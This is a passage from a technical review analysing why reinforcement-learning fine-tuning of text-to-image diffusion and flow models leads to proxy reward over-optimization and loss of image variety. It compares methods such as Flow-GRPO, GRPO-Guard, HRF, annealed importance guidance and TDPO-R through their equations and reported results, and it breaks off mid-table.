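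They conclude that over-optimization persists at high-noise steps, where clipping is rarely active. The counts support a narrower claim. The upper bound was inactive at every step, so clipping never limited updates from above-average images, and it differed between steps only for below-average ones. A step whose ratio stays near 1 has also barely moved, by the measure that clipping uses. Their concern still has some basis, because the ratio is less sensitive to velocity changes at high noise. In the worked case, the velocity at $t = 0.9$ could change nine times as much as at $t = 0.1$ before producing the same shift in the ratio. Deterministic sampling uses only the velocity to produce the finished image, and at high noise the clip range would limit the velocity only loosely even without the drift.

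### Why low-noise steps get the largest gradients

Clipping decides whether a sample contributes to the update. How much it contributes depends on how steeply the log ratio changes with the weights. The mean $\mu_\theta$ contains the velocity multiplied by $-\beta\,\Delta t$, where $\beta = 1 + \sigma_t^2(1-t)/(2t)$. At the start of a batch, when $\Delta\mu = 0$, one sample's gradient at step $t$ is therefore, apart from its sign,

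$$A\;\frac{\beta\sqrt{\Delta t}}{\sigma_t}\;\epsilon \cdot \frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor $\beta\sqrt{\Delta t}/\sigma_t$ also sets the relative shift $\delta$. A narrow Gaussian is sensitive to small changes in its mean, so the steps with the least added noise produce the largest gradients.

Flow-GRPO's choice of $\sigma_t$ holds $\beta$ constant at $1 + \eta^2/2$, so the imbalance between steps comes from $\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$. This factor is 3 at $t = 0.1$ and 1/3 at $t = 0.9$. With equal step lengths, the gradient's noise term is therefore nine times larger at $t = 0.1$, where noise is low, than at $t = 0.9$.

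Real samplers widen the gap, because the shift formula given earlier also makes the low-noise steps longer. In a chain of ten steps with $s = 3$, the second step starts at $t = 0.96$ and covers 0.04 of the noise range, while the last starts at $t = 0.25$ and covers the remaining 0.25. With these values, the factor makes the last step's gradient about 22 times larger than the second's. Wang and colleagues found that measured gradients in Flow-GRPO varied about 20-fold, growing as the noise fell. The close match is partly luck, since the measured gradients also depend on how strongly the velocity responds to the weights at each noise level.

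This seems to contradict the calculation by Lee and colleagues, who found that newer policy-gradient methods concentrate on the high-noise steps, but they calculated the average push towards higher reward, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the size of the gradients, most of which is chance. The random nudge at step $t$ has size $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, so its influence on the image's reward, and hence on $A$, carries that factor too. Multiplying it by $\beta\sqrt{\Delta t}/\sigma_t$ gives $\beta\,\Delta t$, so $\sigma_t$ cancels. Weak noise therefore makes the gradients larger without enlarging the useful part of them, and much of what the low-noise steps contribute in Flow-GRPO is random.

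An experiment by Xue and colleagues also suggests that large gradients aren't necessarily useful ones. They trained an image version of HunyuanVideo, a video generator, on five choices of steps: the first 30% of the chain, the last 40%, a random 30%, a random 60%, and all of it. The first 30% contributed disproportionately to the reward, but training on those steps alone did worse than training on all of them. They think this is probably because the model got no practice at late refinement. By default, they skip a random 40% of the steps to save compute. The experiment measured only reward, not hacking.

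DanceGRPO helps test whether uneven gradients cause reward hacking, because its constant $\sigma_t$ removes most of the unevenness. With $\sigma_t = 0.3$ and equal step lengths, the gradient factor is only 1.4 times larger at $t = 0.1$ than at $t = 0.9$, compared with nine times for Flow-GRPO. In the ten-step chain, this factor grows about threefold from the first step to the last. Reward hacking still occurred in DanceGRPO's FLUX run on HPSv2.1. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, its hacked images had distinct horizontal and vertical stripes. Hacking evidently doesn't require a 20-fold imbalance, though such an imbalance could still make it worse.

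### How GRPO-Guard corrects the ratio and the gradients

GRPO-Guard changes two parts of the training. Ratio normalization adds the drift term back to the log ratio and multiplies the result by $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$:

$$\log \hat{r}_t = \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\Big(\log r_t + \frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}\Big) = -\Delta\mu \cdot \epsilon$$

Adding the drift term centres the log ratio on zero, so an above-average image can reach the upper bound. The multiplication removes the dependence on noise strength, so one clip range has roughly the same effect at every step. The result is no longer a true probability ratio, but its values are so close to 1 that this hardly affects the size of any one update. The main effect is on which samples contribute to training.

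After normalization, the gradient at each step is proportional to $\beta\,\Delta t\,\epsilon$, which still favours long steps. The second correction, gradient balancing, divides each step's loss by $\Delta t$ and leaves $\beta\,\epsilon$. The 20-fold variation across steps falls to about 2.5-fold. (For DanceGRPO, where $\beta$ varies, the paper prints a weight of $\beta/\Delta t$. Cancelling the factor would need $1/(\beta\,\Delta t)$, but $\beta$ is close to 1 over most of the chain, so the difference is small.)

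verl-omni instead attributes the unbalanced ratio to the use of a single random noise sample per step, which makes the gradients erratic and the clipping aggressive. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replace ratio clipping in their method, Flow-DPPO, with a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new models, which can be computed exactly when each step is Gaussian. For two Gaussians with the same spread, that divergence is $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2/(2\sigma_t^2\Delta t)$, the same term that causes the drift. Flow-DPPO blocks an update only when the divergence is over a threshold and the update would increase it further. They report that this method stays stable over repeated passes through the same images, whereas ratio clipping degrades.

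### Results at a similar proxy score

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO, with and without their corrections. They built a gold score from three reward models not used in training: HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a general-purpose scorer of images and text. They divided each reward by its value for the original model and averaged the three results, so the original model has a gold score of 1.00.

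| Base model and proxy | Proxy before training | Proxy, standard method | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Gold, standard method | Gold, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5 Medium, text rendering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5 Medium, PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
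| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

In each row, the proxy scores are nearly equal and the gold score is higher with GRPO-Guard, though by widely varying amounts. On text rendering, the corrections recovered almost all of the lost gold score for Stable Diffusion 3.5. On GenEval, they recovered less than a third of it, and the model still ended well below where it began. The GenEval run was the longest of the five, at 1,860 training steps.

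The averages are imperfect because they divide by the original model's scores, and ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary. After text-rendering training, ImageReward and UnifiedReward both fell by 0.24, but that was a 23% drop for ImageReward (1.06 to 0.82) and a 7% drop for UnifiedReward (3.31 to 3.07). ImageReward therefore has an outsized influence on the average. GRPO-Guard's advantage doesn't depend on ImageReward, though, since all three scores are higher with GRPO-Guard in all five rows. GRPO-Guard also trained at a third of the standard learning rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two thirds of it on FLUX. It still reached the same proxy scores in the same number of training steps, so its advantage did not come simply from training less, but smaller updates might by themselves explain part of it.

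The PickScore row shows that the gold score can miss reward hacking. By that measure, Flow-GRPO improved the model by 16% with no sign of hacking, but in the images Wang and colleagues found nearly identical faces across random seeds and distorted body proportions. Per-image scores can't detect the repeated faces, and none of the three seems to penalize the distorted proportions.

Human raters compared GRPO-Guard with the standard methods on 100 pairs of images for the GenEval and text-rendering models, judging image quality, match to the prompt and overall quality. Wang and colleagues chart the wins, ties and losses and describe a clear advantage for GRPO-Guard in image quality and overall quality. With 100 pairs, a method's share of wins has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, so a clear advantage is unlikely to be chance. The raters did not compare either set of images with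 the original model's, so we can't tell from these votes how much damage remained.

Wang and colleagues ran an ablation on the text-rendering task, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 for 480 steps with each variant. Centring the ratio alone, which leaves the noise-dependent imbalance between steps in place, substantially reduced the fall in the gold score. Equalizing the spread across steps as well reduced the fall further and slightly slowed the proxy's rise. They also tried the weighting from the earlier TempFlow-GRPO, which multiplies each step's loss by $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$ and leaves the ratio uncorrected. This weighting gives the same gradient at each step as ratio normalization at the start of a batch, but the proxy rose much faster and the gold score collapsed much earlier.

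Although the gradients at different denoising steps were in nearly the same proportion, the outcome depended heavily on whether clipping worked. This suggests that unchecked updates from high-scoring images, at all steps, contribute more to reward hacking than the extra weight on low-noise steps. The evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues compared these variants by training step rather than at equal proxy gain, so the run with TempFlow-GRPO's weighting may have hacked sooner only because it optimized faster.

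Apart from one added comparison, every hacked model in these experiments was trained without a KL penalty. The original Flow-GRPO includes this penalty, so the version Wang and colleagues call Flow-GRPO lacks its main safeguard. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* adds a text-rendering test with a KL coefficient of 0.04. The penalty substantially slowed Flow-GRPO's learning, and GRPO-Guard reached a higher gold score than Flow-GRPO when both used it. As described earlier, a light penalty gave a better trade-off in the experiments by He and colleagues.

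A KL penalty is uneven across steps as well. At each step it equals the squared shift of the mean from the original model, divided by $2\sigma_t^2\Delta t$. Under Flow-GRPO's noise formula and equal step lengths, the same change in velocity is penalized 81 times as heavily at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. The penalty therefore constrains the low-noise steps more than the high-noise steps. If some hacking survives a KL penalty, one would expect more of it in layout and composition than in texture, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

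### Inside a hacked model

Wang and colleagues also compared a hacked model with the original by decoding each model's predicted clean image at successive denoising steps. At high noise, the hacked model's predictions were simple and uniform. They contained the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, but little of the surrounding scene, and the layout seemed fixed too early to allow variation. At low noise, the hacked model could no longer refine detail. Noise and artifacts remained even in the last steps, where the original model produces a clean picture.

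The damage therefore occurs throughout the denoising chain, and Wang and colleagues interpret this as support for their account, in which above-average images go unclipped at every step. The rewards could also produce this pattern, because GenEval and a spelling check both ignore empty backgrounds and leftover noise. In the text-rendering runs, lettering covered more and more of the image during training until the surrounding scene had almost vanished. So the layout changed even though the low-noise gradients were by far the largest.

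Both kinds of damage are hard to trace. Low-noise updates could have ruined the layout, because all steps share weights, and the leftover noise could come from odd half-finished images produced by the high-noise steps. The weight-switching test described earlier could settle where the leftover noise comes from, but Wang and colleagues did not run it. If the original weights removed all the noise from the hacked model's half-finished image, the cause would be how training changed the network at the low-noise steps. If they also left noise behind, the problem would have begun earlier in the chain.

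## Do the high-noise steps cause the loss of variety?

Loss of variety seems easier to trace to particular steps than leftover noise. The first steps of sampling fix an image's layout, and by the last steps the network can change little except detail. So if a fine-tuned model produces the same composition from every starting noise, it must behave differently from the original model at the high-noise steps.

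This argument is sound for layout but weaker for skin texture, lighting and rendering style, which are determined at later steps, where a model could also lose variety. It also shows only that the network's behaviour changed at high noise. Training on other steps could have caused that change, because all steps share weights. This happened with DRaFT-1, whose models lost variety even though its gradient covers only the last sampling step.

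### Where an ordinary chain decides variety

In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much each part of the denoising chain affects the variety of the images. They generated groups of images that shared one noisy image up to a given step and then separated, and compared the images in each group using DreamSim, a network built to match human judgments of similarity. The later the images separated, the more alike they were, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in similarity. The paper uses this result to justify a penalty on the first steps only.

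A toy example from Jena and colleagues shows why the high-noise steps matter so much. Suppose the data consist of two equally common "images", the numbers +1 and −1. A noisy value $x$, with signal weight $\alpha$ and noise weight $\sigma$, came from +1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\alpha x/\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose the value is $x = \alpha$, which is +1 with its signal scaled down and no noise added. At $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.95$, the probability of ending at +1 is 55%, so the outcome is still almost undecided. At $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 0.31$, the probability is practically 100%, and the remaining steps can only move the value towards +1. Jena and colleagues ran a simulation with two narrow peaks in place of the two numbers. Sampling from a high-noise point reached both peaks, while sampling from a low-noise point reached only the nearest one.

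Both results describe normal generation. They show that most of the variety comes from the high-noise steps and so could be lost there, but they don't show that fine-tuning removes it there.

### Why maximizing reward removes variety at all

The proof by Jena and colleagues that unpenalized training collapses concerns only the finished images. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model produces image $x$ for some prompt, and $r(x)$ its reward. Training maximizes the average reward, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier $\beta$ for that constraint, the quantity to maximize is

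$$\int p(x)\,[\,r(x) - \beta\,]\,dx + \beta$$

If $r(x)$ is below $\beta$, any probability on $x$ lowers the total, so the best $p(x)$ is zero. If $r(x)$ is above $\beta$, adding probability always raises the total, so the best $p(x)$ would be infinite, which is impossible because probabilities add up to 1. So $\beta$ must equal the highest reward, and all the probability goes to the image with that reward. If several images tie, any mixture of them is optimal, so a little variety can remain.

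The proof doesn't involve the denoising chain, so it doesn't single out any step. It also implies that variety can disappear even when the signal sent to the steps has no error.

Liu and colleagues describe the way to this end point with a simple equation. They divide the images for one prompt into kinds, such as different compositions. The share $w_k$ of each kind grows or shrinks with training time $\tau$ according to how its average reward $\bar r_k$ compares with the overall average $\bar r$:

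$$\frac{dw_k}{d\tau} = w_k\,(\bar r_k - \bar r)$$

Suppose two compositions start with equal shares and one scores 0.1 higher. The ratio of their shares grows as $e^{0.1\tau}$, reaching 7.4 at $\tau = 20$ and 148 at $\tau = 50$, so a small but steady preference is enough for one composition to crowd out the other. This equation doesn't involve denoising steps either.

One might still hope to find the loss by looking for steps that have become less random. In policy-gradient fine-tuning of flow models, no step does. Developers fix the strength of the added noise in advance, so each step's entropy, a measure of randomness, is

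$$H_t = \frac{d}{2}\log\!\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the latent. The network's weights don't appear in it. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) starts from this puzzle, that Flow-GRPO loses diversity although its entropy stays constant.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, explain how fine-tuning can reduce variety. The mean of each denoising step varies smoothly with the noisy image, so making one rewarded path more probable bends neighbouring paths towards it, until many starting noises lead to the same picture. Their explanation does not show at which steps the paths bend most.

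### Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning

Barceló and colleagues tried to preserve variety by leaving the noisiest steps out of training. Their method is Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning, the HRF of the earlier comparison on the aesthetic score. One round of training goes like this:

1. Choose a starting step from a window. In the standard setting, the chain has 40 steps and the windows cover steps 8–12, 18–22 and 28–32, counted from pure noise.
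2. Generate a finished image with the current model.
3. Add fresh noise to that image, up to the level of the starting step, several times over.
4. Denoise each noisy copy to the end, score the results, and apply DDPO to those steps only.

The window slides after every eight iterations. The appendix counts steps from the other end, but the standard windows are symmetrical, so they are the same either way. In the standard setting, the first eight steps never receive an update. The noisy copies also share whatever structure remains under the noise, so in the later windows the reward mostly compares images that have similar layouts but different details.

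To choose its starting step, the variant HRF-D denoises from every step and picks the one that maximizes

$$(R_t - R_{t+1}) - \beta D_t$$

where $R_t$ is the reward after denoising from step $t$, and $D_t$ is the average distance between the resulting images and the ones they started from. This favours a step where the reward changes sharply and the images stay close to their starting points.

Besides the aesthetic score, the experiments included two tasks based on JPEG file size, one rewarding large files and the other small files. All methods used the same learning rate on these two tasks.

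| Model | File size, rewarded for being large | Vendi score | File size, rewarded for being small | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.26 | 10.34 | 17.26 | 10.34 |
| DDPO | 21.59 | 8.63 | 5.30 | 13.04 |
| HRF | 23.81 | 9.84 | 8.40 | 11.92 |
| HRF-D | 38.77 | 10.30 | 5.20 | 12.80 |

When large files were rewarded, HRF gained more reward than DDPO and lost less than a third as much variety. This is the best evidence in Barceló and colleagues' work that training on the high-noise steps causes the loss of variety. HRF-D did better still, but it can start from any step, and they don't report which steps it started from, so its results can't be attributed to leaving the high-noise steps untrained.

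When small files were rewarded, the Vendi score, a measure of variety, rose under every method, and DDPO and HRF-D ended close together on both reward and variety. Barceló and colleagues consider a score near the original model's ideal, since a higher one may come from images unlike anything that model would produce. DDPO's score was the furthest from the original's. But training on the whole chain evidently doesn't reduce variety under every reward.

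They also conclude that not every step needs fine-tuning, and HRF's results support this. Its reward improved on all three tasks, although even its noisiest window started at step 3. Training only the early steps can also work. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes Granular-GRPO as training only the first 8 of 16 steps, on the view that these have an outsized effect on the final image. Since training at either end of the chain can raise the reward, a higher reward does little to show which steps cause the loss of variety.

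HRF and DRaFT-1 both leave the noisiest steps out of training, but only DRaFT-1 collapsed. This is also hard to explain if training at high noise is the cause. The two methods differ in base model, algorithm and amount of reward gained, and any of these could explain the different outcomes.

### Annealed importance guidance

Jena and colleagues left training alone and changed how the fine-tuned model generates images. Annealed importance guidance runs the original and the fine-tuned network at every step and blends their outputs:

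$$f(x_t, t) = \gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t, t) + \big(1 - \gamma(t)\big)\,f_\theta(x_t, t)$$

$$\gamma(t) = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Big)^p$$

The weight $\gamma$ falls from 1 at pure noise, where only the original model is used, to 0 at the end, where only the fine-tuned model is used. The formula comes from annealed importance sampling, which moves gradually from an easy distribution to a hard one through weighted products of the two. A diffusion network estimates the gradient of a log probability, and the logarithm of a weighted product is a weighted sum of logarithms, so blending the two models' outputs approximates sampling from such products.

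They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2, which gave four models. For each of 40 prompts, they generated 50 images and compared the spread of those images with the original model's. They varied $p$ from 1 to 5 and plotted reward against variety. They drew the same curves for two alternatives, a KL penalty during training and LoRA scaling, which shrinks the added weights after training. Annealed importance guidance gave the best variety for a given reward on the PickScore models, but its lead was smaller on the HPSv2 models.

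Human raters also preferred the blended model. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, participants compared nine images from plain DRaFT with nine from the blended model for the same prompt. They clearly preferred the blended images for variety and quality, and the match to the prompt did not suffer. These votes are stronger evidence than the automatic measures, which all treat distance from the original model as lost variety and so favour any method that mixes the original back in.

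Jena and colleagues trained their models only with DRaFT-1, so the high-noise steps never received a gradient. Variety still returned when the original model did most of the denoising at those steps. This supports the claim that the fine-tuned network's behaviour at high noise reduces variety, and it counts against the claim that variety is lost only when those steps are trained.

The evidence that the loss begins at high noise is still indirect, because the original model has most of the weight well beyond the high-noise steps. With $p = 2$, which Jena and colleagues used for their qualitative comparisons, the original model's weight $\gamma$ is still 0.75 halfway through the time range and stays above one half until 29% of the range is left. With $p = 5$, the original model dominates until the last 13%. LoRA scaling is a partial control because it weakens the fine-tuning evenly across all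 steps. It recovered less of the original model's variety at similar reward, particularly on SDXL. The missing control is the reverse schedule, with the fine-tuned model first and the original last. If that recovered as much variety at the same reward, the position of the original model in the chain wouldn't matter.

### Replacing single steps, and repairing a collapsed model

*Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* tests the first step's effect more directly. Gandikota and Bau used the original SDXL for the first step of a distilled model that samples in four steps, and left the other three unchanged. They generated 100 images for each of five prompts and measured variety as the average DreamSim distance between them. The distilled model scored 0.264, the hybrid 0.350 and the original 0.337. Skipping the distilled model's first step also increased variety, but somewhat reduced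 quality.

Replacing the first step with the original model's step places the loss of variety there far more precisely than blending does, but the models tested had lost their variety through distillation and had never been trained on a reward. The first step also covers a quarter of the chain. Variety was highest when the original model's step used almost no guidance. Guidance, which amplifies the prompt's influence, tends to make images more alike, so some of the gain may come from using less of it and not from the original weights. Making the same replacement in a reward-tuned model and measuring both reward and variety would directly test the claim about behaviour at high noise.

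In *ReNFT*, Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026) repaired reward-tuned models by training them further. They began with versions of a generator that had collapsed under PickScore or GenEval, and generated two images for each prompt and starting noise. The first image used the original model for every third step, beginning with the first. The second used the fine-tuned model with an empty prompt for every third step, which reveals what fine-tuning has added to every image. They ranked each pair with the same reward as before, then trained the model towards the better image and away from the worse. For PickScore, at least half of the preferred images had to be generated the first way.

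After 50 training steps, the repaired models kept about 99% of the collapsed models' reward, and variety was 58.8% higher on PickScore and 55.0% higher on GenEval. Bao and colleagues conclude that collapse suppresses the original model's images without deleting them. That seems right, since so few updates brought variety back. They also add a special update at pure noise, arguing that early decisions shape the overall structure. But the original model's steps were spread along the whole denoising chain, so the recovered variety can't be attributed to the first steps alone.

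### When a changed layout is the improvement

Using the original model for the high-noise steps works less well when the reward concerns layout. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a high-reward image is close to each image the original model would have made. They think this usually holds for style but may fail for the number or position of objects. They found little improvement in how well images matched their prompts.

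The GenEval model that Zhang and Liu examined shows how large such a change can be. They compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the public version fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO, sampling both deterministically from the same starting noises. On 31 prompts such as "a cup left of an umbrella", the original model never produced a correct image in 32 attempts. With 128 attempts per prompt, it drew both objects in 28% of the images and arranged them as asked in only 5% of those. The fine-tuned model produced a correct image 93% of the time.

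The fine-tuned network turns the same starting noise into a different layout, so it almost certainly behaves differently at high noise. In this case, the training was meant to change the layout. If the original model set the layout for these prompts, the cup would usually end up on the wrong side of the umbrella again, however well the fine-tuned model finished the picture.

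## Does primacy bias explain the hacking better than any denoising step?

The explanations so far attribute hacking to some position in the sampling chain. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also consider the course of training. They argue that hacking comes partly from primacy bias, the tendency of a reinforcement learner to overfit the data it trained on first. Their method, TDPO-R, periodically erases part of an auxiliary network, and image models trained with it scored higher on rewards not used in training. However, the auxiliary network never generates an image, and primacy bias is only one possible explanation for why erasing part of that network helps.

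### Two meanings of "early"

"Early" can mean early in sampling, when the image is still mostly noise, or early in training, when the model has had only a few updates. The two are independent, because the first update of a run can train the last denoising step, and a high-noise step can receive updates until the run ends. Primacy bias concerns only the course of training.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the effect with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They let the agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on them, and then resumed ordinary training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new data points. In another test, an agent that made nine updates per action performed poorly. A freshly initialized agent learned quickly from the data the first had collected, so the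 data was good enough and the first agent's network had become unable to learn from it.

Their remedy is to periodically reinitialize the last layers of the network, or the whole network if it is small. They keep the replay buffer, a store of past data from which the agent can quickly relearn. Emptying the buffer as well greatly hurt performance.

DDPO has no replay buffer. In each epoch (one round of sampling and training), it generates new images with the current model, trains on them and discards them. Any lasting effect of early training must therefore come through the weights or running statistics such as the average reward.

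In work on language models, "primacy bias" has a third sense. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, count everything a model learned before reinforcement learning as its early experience. In a toy experiment, they trained a classifier of handwritten digits on a skewed mix of digits and then fine-tuned it with GRPO. Fine-tuning reduced the range of problems it could solve, which did not happen when they started from random weights. This resembles a loss of variety, but they attribute it to the model staying too close to its pre-trained starting point. In diffusion fine-tuning, keeping the model close to the original, for example with a light KL penalty or shrunken LoRA weights, usually protects against hacking, so this sense of primacy bias would suggest nearly the opposite remedy.

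### How TDPO trains

TDPO (temporal diffusion policy optimization) adds two things to DDPO: a critic, and updates that each cover a single denoising step. Zhang and colleagues think that methods which grade only the finished image ignore the sequential nature of denoising, and that this mismatch encourages overfitting to the final score. Ordinary reward models can't grade noisy images reliably, and retraining them to do so would be expensive. Instead, Zhang and colleagues train a small network, the critic, alongside the image model. One epoch goes like this:

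1. Generate 256 images in 50 steps each and keep all the intermediate noisy images.
2. Score each finished image with the reward model to get $R(x_0, c)$.
3. Have the critic predict that score from each noisy image, and subtract the prediction from the real score. The difference is the temporal reward,

$$\mathcal{T}(x_t, c) = R(x_0, c) - \hat{R}_\phi(x_t, c)$$

4. Go through the denoising steps one at a time, starting with the noisiest. At each step, update the image model by policy gradient, with $\mathcal{T}$ in place of the reward, and update the critic's weights $\phi$ to reduce the squared error $(\hat{R}_\phi(x_t, c) - R(x_0, c))^2$.

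The critic is small because it reuses the reward model's encoder, which turns each decoded noisy image into features. Five linear layers, with 1024, 128, 64, 16 and 1 outputs, then turn the features into a predicted score. When Zhang and colleagues trained on HPSv2 but gave the critic the encoder from the aesthetic score, the reward rose significantly less.

### The temporal reward is the final reward minus a baseline

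The critic's best possible prediction is the average final score of all the images that could develop from $x_t$. Suppose images for some prompt score 5.5 on average and one particular image scores 6.0. From pure noise, the critic can hardly do better than predicting 5.5, so the temporal reward is 0.5. Halfway through the chain, the composition is visible and the critic might predict 5.9, so the temporal reward is 0.1. At the last step, it can predict nearly 6.0, and the temporal reward is close to zero. So $\mathcal{T}$ measures how far the finished image's score exceeds the critic's prediction, not the quality of the noisy image, and it shrinks as the critic improves.

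Subtracting a prediction of this kind leaves the average update unchanged. Let $b(x_t)$ be any number that depends on the noisy image but not on the random step that the sampler takes next. Its average contribution to the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b(x_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,\big] = b(x_t)\,\nabla_\theta \int p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,dx_{t-1} = 0$$

because the probabilities of all possible next images always add up to 1. Apart from the effects of clipping, TDPO therefore pushes each step in the same average direction as a method that gives every step the full score of the finished image. If that shared score caused the hacking, the critic would not remove the cause. Later methods that score intermediate images directly do change the signal itself.

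(The paper's formal definition attaches the temporal reward to the image after the step, but its gradient formula uses the image before it. The gradient formula is presumably the right one, since under the other definition a perfect critic would reduce the average signal to zero.)

The critic does make each update less random. It removes most of the randomness at the low-noise steps, where $x_t$ already determines nearly the whole image and the critic can predict the score well. If DDPO's low-noise gradients are as large and as random as Flow-GRPO's, a critic may help mainly by making those updates less random. That would be an effect of denoising steps rather than of early training.

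*DPOK* (2023) used such a critic before TDPO. It subtracts a learned prediction from the final reward, fits that prediction with the same squared error, and describes this as variance reduction. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51 and the aesthetic score from 5.57 to 5.60. Zhang and colleagues left DPOK out of their experiments because it performs worse than DDPO and AlignProp and their computing resources were limited. Including it would have been informative, since DPOK has a similar critic but not the single-step updates.

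DDPO also subtracts a baseline, a running average of past rewards. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared this baseline with the average reward of other images generated by the current model in the same round. The current average consistently led to higher rewards, possibly because the running average lags behind the improving model. Through this lag, earlier training mildly distorts later updates without involving neurons.

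### Held-out scores at equal proxy gain

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LoRA on three rewards. During training, they plotted a held-out score against the training reward, a comparison they call cross-reward generalization.

| Training reward (proxy) | Training prompts | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 45 animal names | ImageReward |
| PickScore | The same 45 names | HPSv2 |
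| HPSv2 | 802 prompts from HPD | PickScore |

In all three settings, TDPO and TDPO-R kept higher held-out scores than DDPO and AlignProp at the same training reward. When the aesthetic score was the training reward, this advantage also held for eight animals not in the training prompts. The test with ImageReward is the strictest of the three because PickScore and HPSv2 are closely related.

The images support the scores. At an aesthetic score of about 7, AlignProp produced paintings in a single style. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish". TDPO and TDPO-R produced both paintings and photographs, with more varied backgrounds.

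Lamba and colleagues' survey credits TDPO-R with better human-rated outputs for the same reward gain, but Zhang and colleagues collected no human ratings and relied on held-out reward models and example images. The survey also says the neurons are in the reward model, but they are in the critic.

### Does updating more often cause hacking?

TDPO makes 100 updates per epoch, one for each denoising step on each half of the images. The original DDPO code makes two. To separate the effect of frequent updates from the effect of the critic, Zhang and colleagues also ran DDPO at TDPO's update frequency. Both versions of DDPO train once on every pair of an image and a denoising step.

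| | DDPO-2 | DDPO-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Image-step pairs per epoch | 12,800 | 12,800 |
| Updates per epoch | 2 | 100 |
| Pairs averaged in each update | 6,400 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

DDPO-100 raised the reward faster for the same number of images, but it hacked more at equal training reward. Nikishin and colleagues found that more updates per action made primacy bias worse, but their agents reused stored data many times. DDPO-100 uses each pair once and moves on to fresh images in the next epoch, so their finding may not explain its extra hacking.

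DDPO-100 differs from DDPO-2 in other ways that could explain the extra hacking. Averaging over 128 pairs instead of 6,400 makes each update noisier. The optimizer, a version of Adam, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so DDPO-100's extra updates can move the weights up to about 17 times as far in an epoch, despite its lower learning rate. The model has also changed up to 99 times since it generated the images, so the importance ratios can drift further, and this kind of drift undermines clipping in GRPO.

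Frequent updates alone don't lead to severe hacking. TDPO makes 100 updates per epoch at the same learning rate, and it hacked less than either version of DDPO. The critic probably accounts for part of the difference, and the way the data is grouped into batches may also matter. Zhang and colleagues argue that 128 different images at one step vary more than a few images at all their steps, because the steps of each image share the same starting noise. They therefore consider small batches safer when they contain different images at one step.

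TDPO's schedule also links the two meanings of "early". Each pass starts with the high-noise steps, when the model has changed least since it generated the images, and ends with the low-noise steps. In *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested the order of updates in SDPO, a later method from the same first author. On a model that samples in very few steps, updating the steps in a fixed order raised the aesthetic score less efficiently than shuffling them, which they attribute to overfitting to the order. They measured only this proxy, so we don't know whether a fixed order also increases hacking.

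### Dormant and active neurons

TDPO-R is TDPO with one addition, the periodic reset of neurons in the critic. It adapts an idea from Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They give each neuron $n$ in a layer of $N$ neurons a score that compares its average activation $a_n(x)$, ignoring sign, with the layer's average:

$$\mathcal{A}_n = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|a_n(x)|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_x\,|a_k(x)|}$$

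A score of 1 is average for the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold and active otherwise.

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons grew throughout training in agents learning to play Atari games. They traced this mainly to moving targets. In an image classifier, the number of dormant neurons fell over time with fixed labels but rose when they reshuffled the labels during training. The agents performed better when dormant neurons were recycled by giving them new random input weights and setting their output weights to zero, which hardly changes what the network computes.

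The share of dormant neurons also rose slowly in TDPO's critic. This fits Sokar and colleagues' explanation, because the critic's target moves too as the image model's scores increase during training. Zhang and colleagues then used the aesthetic score as the training reward, reinitialized different groups of neurons at regular intervals, and compared the held-out scores.

| Network | Neurons reset | Result compared with TDPO |
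|---|---|---|
| Critic | Dormant | The most hacking |
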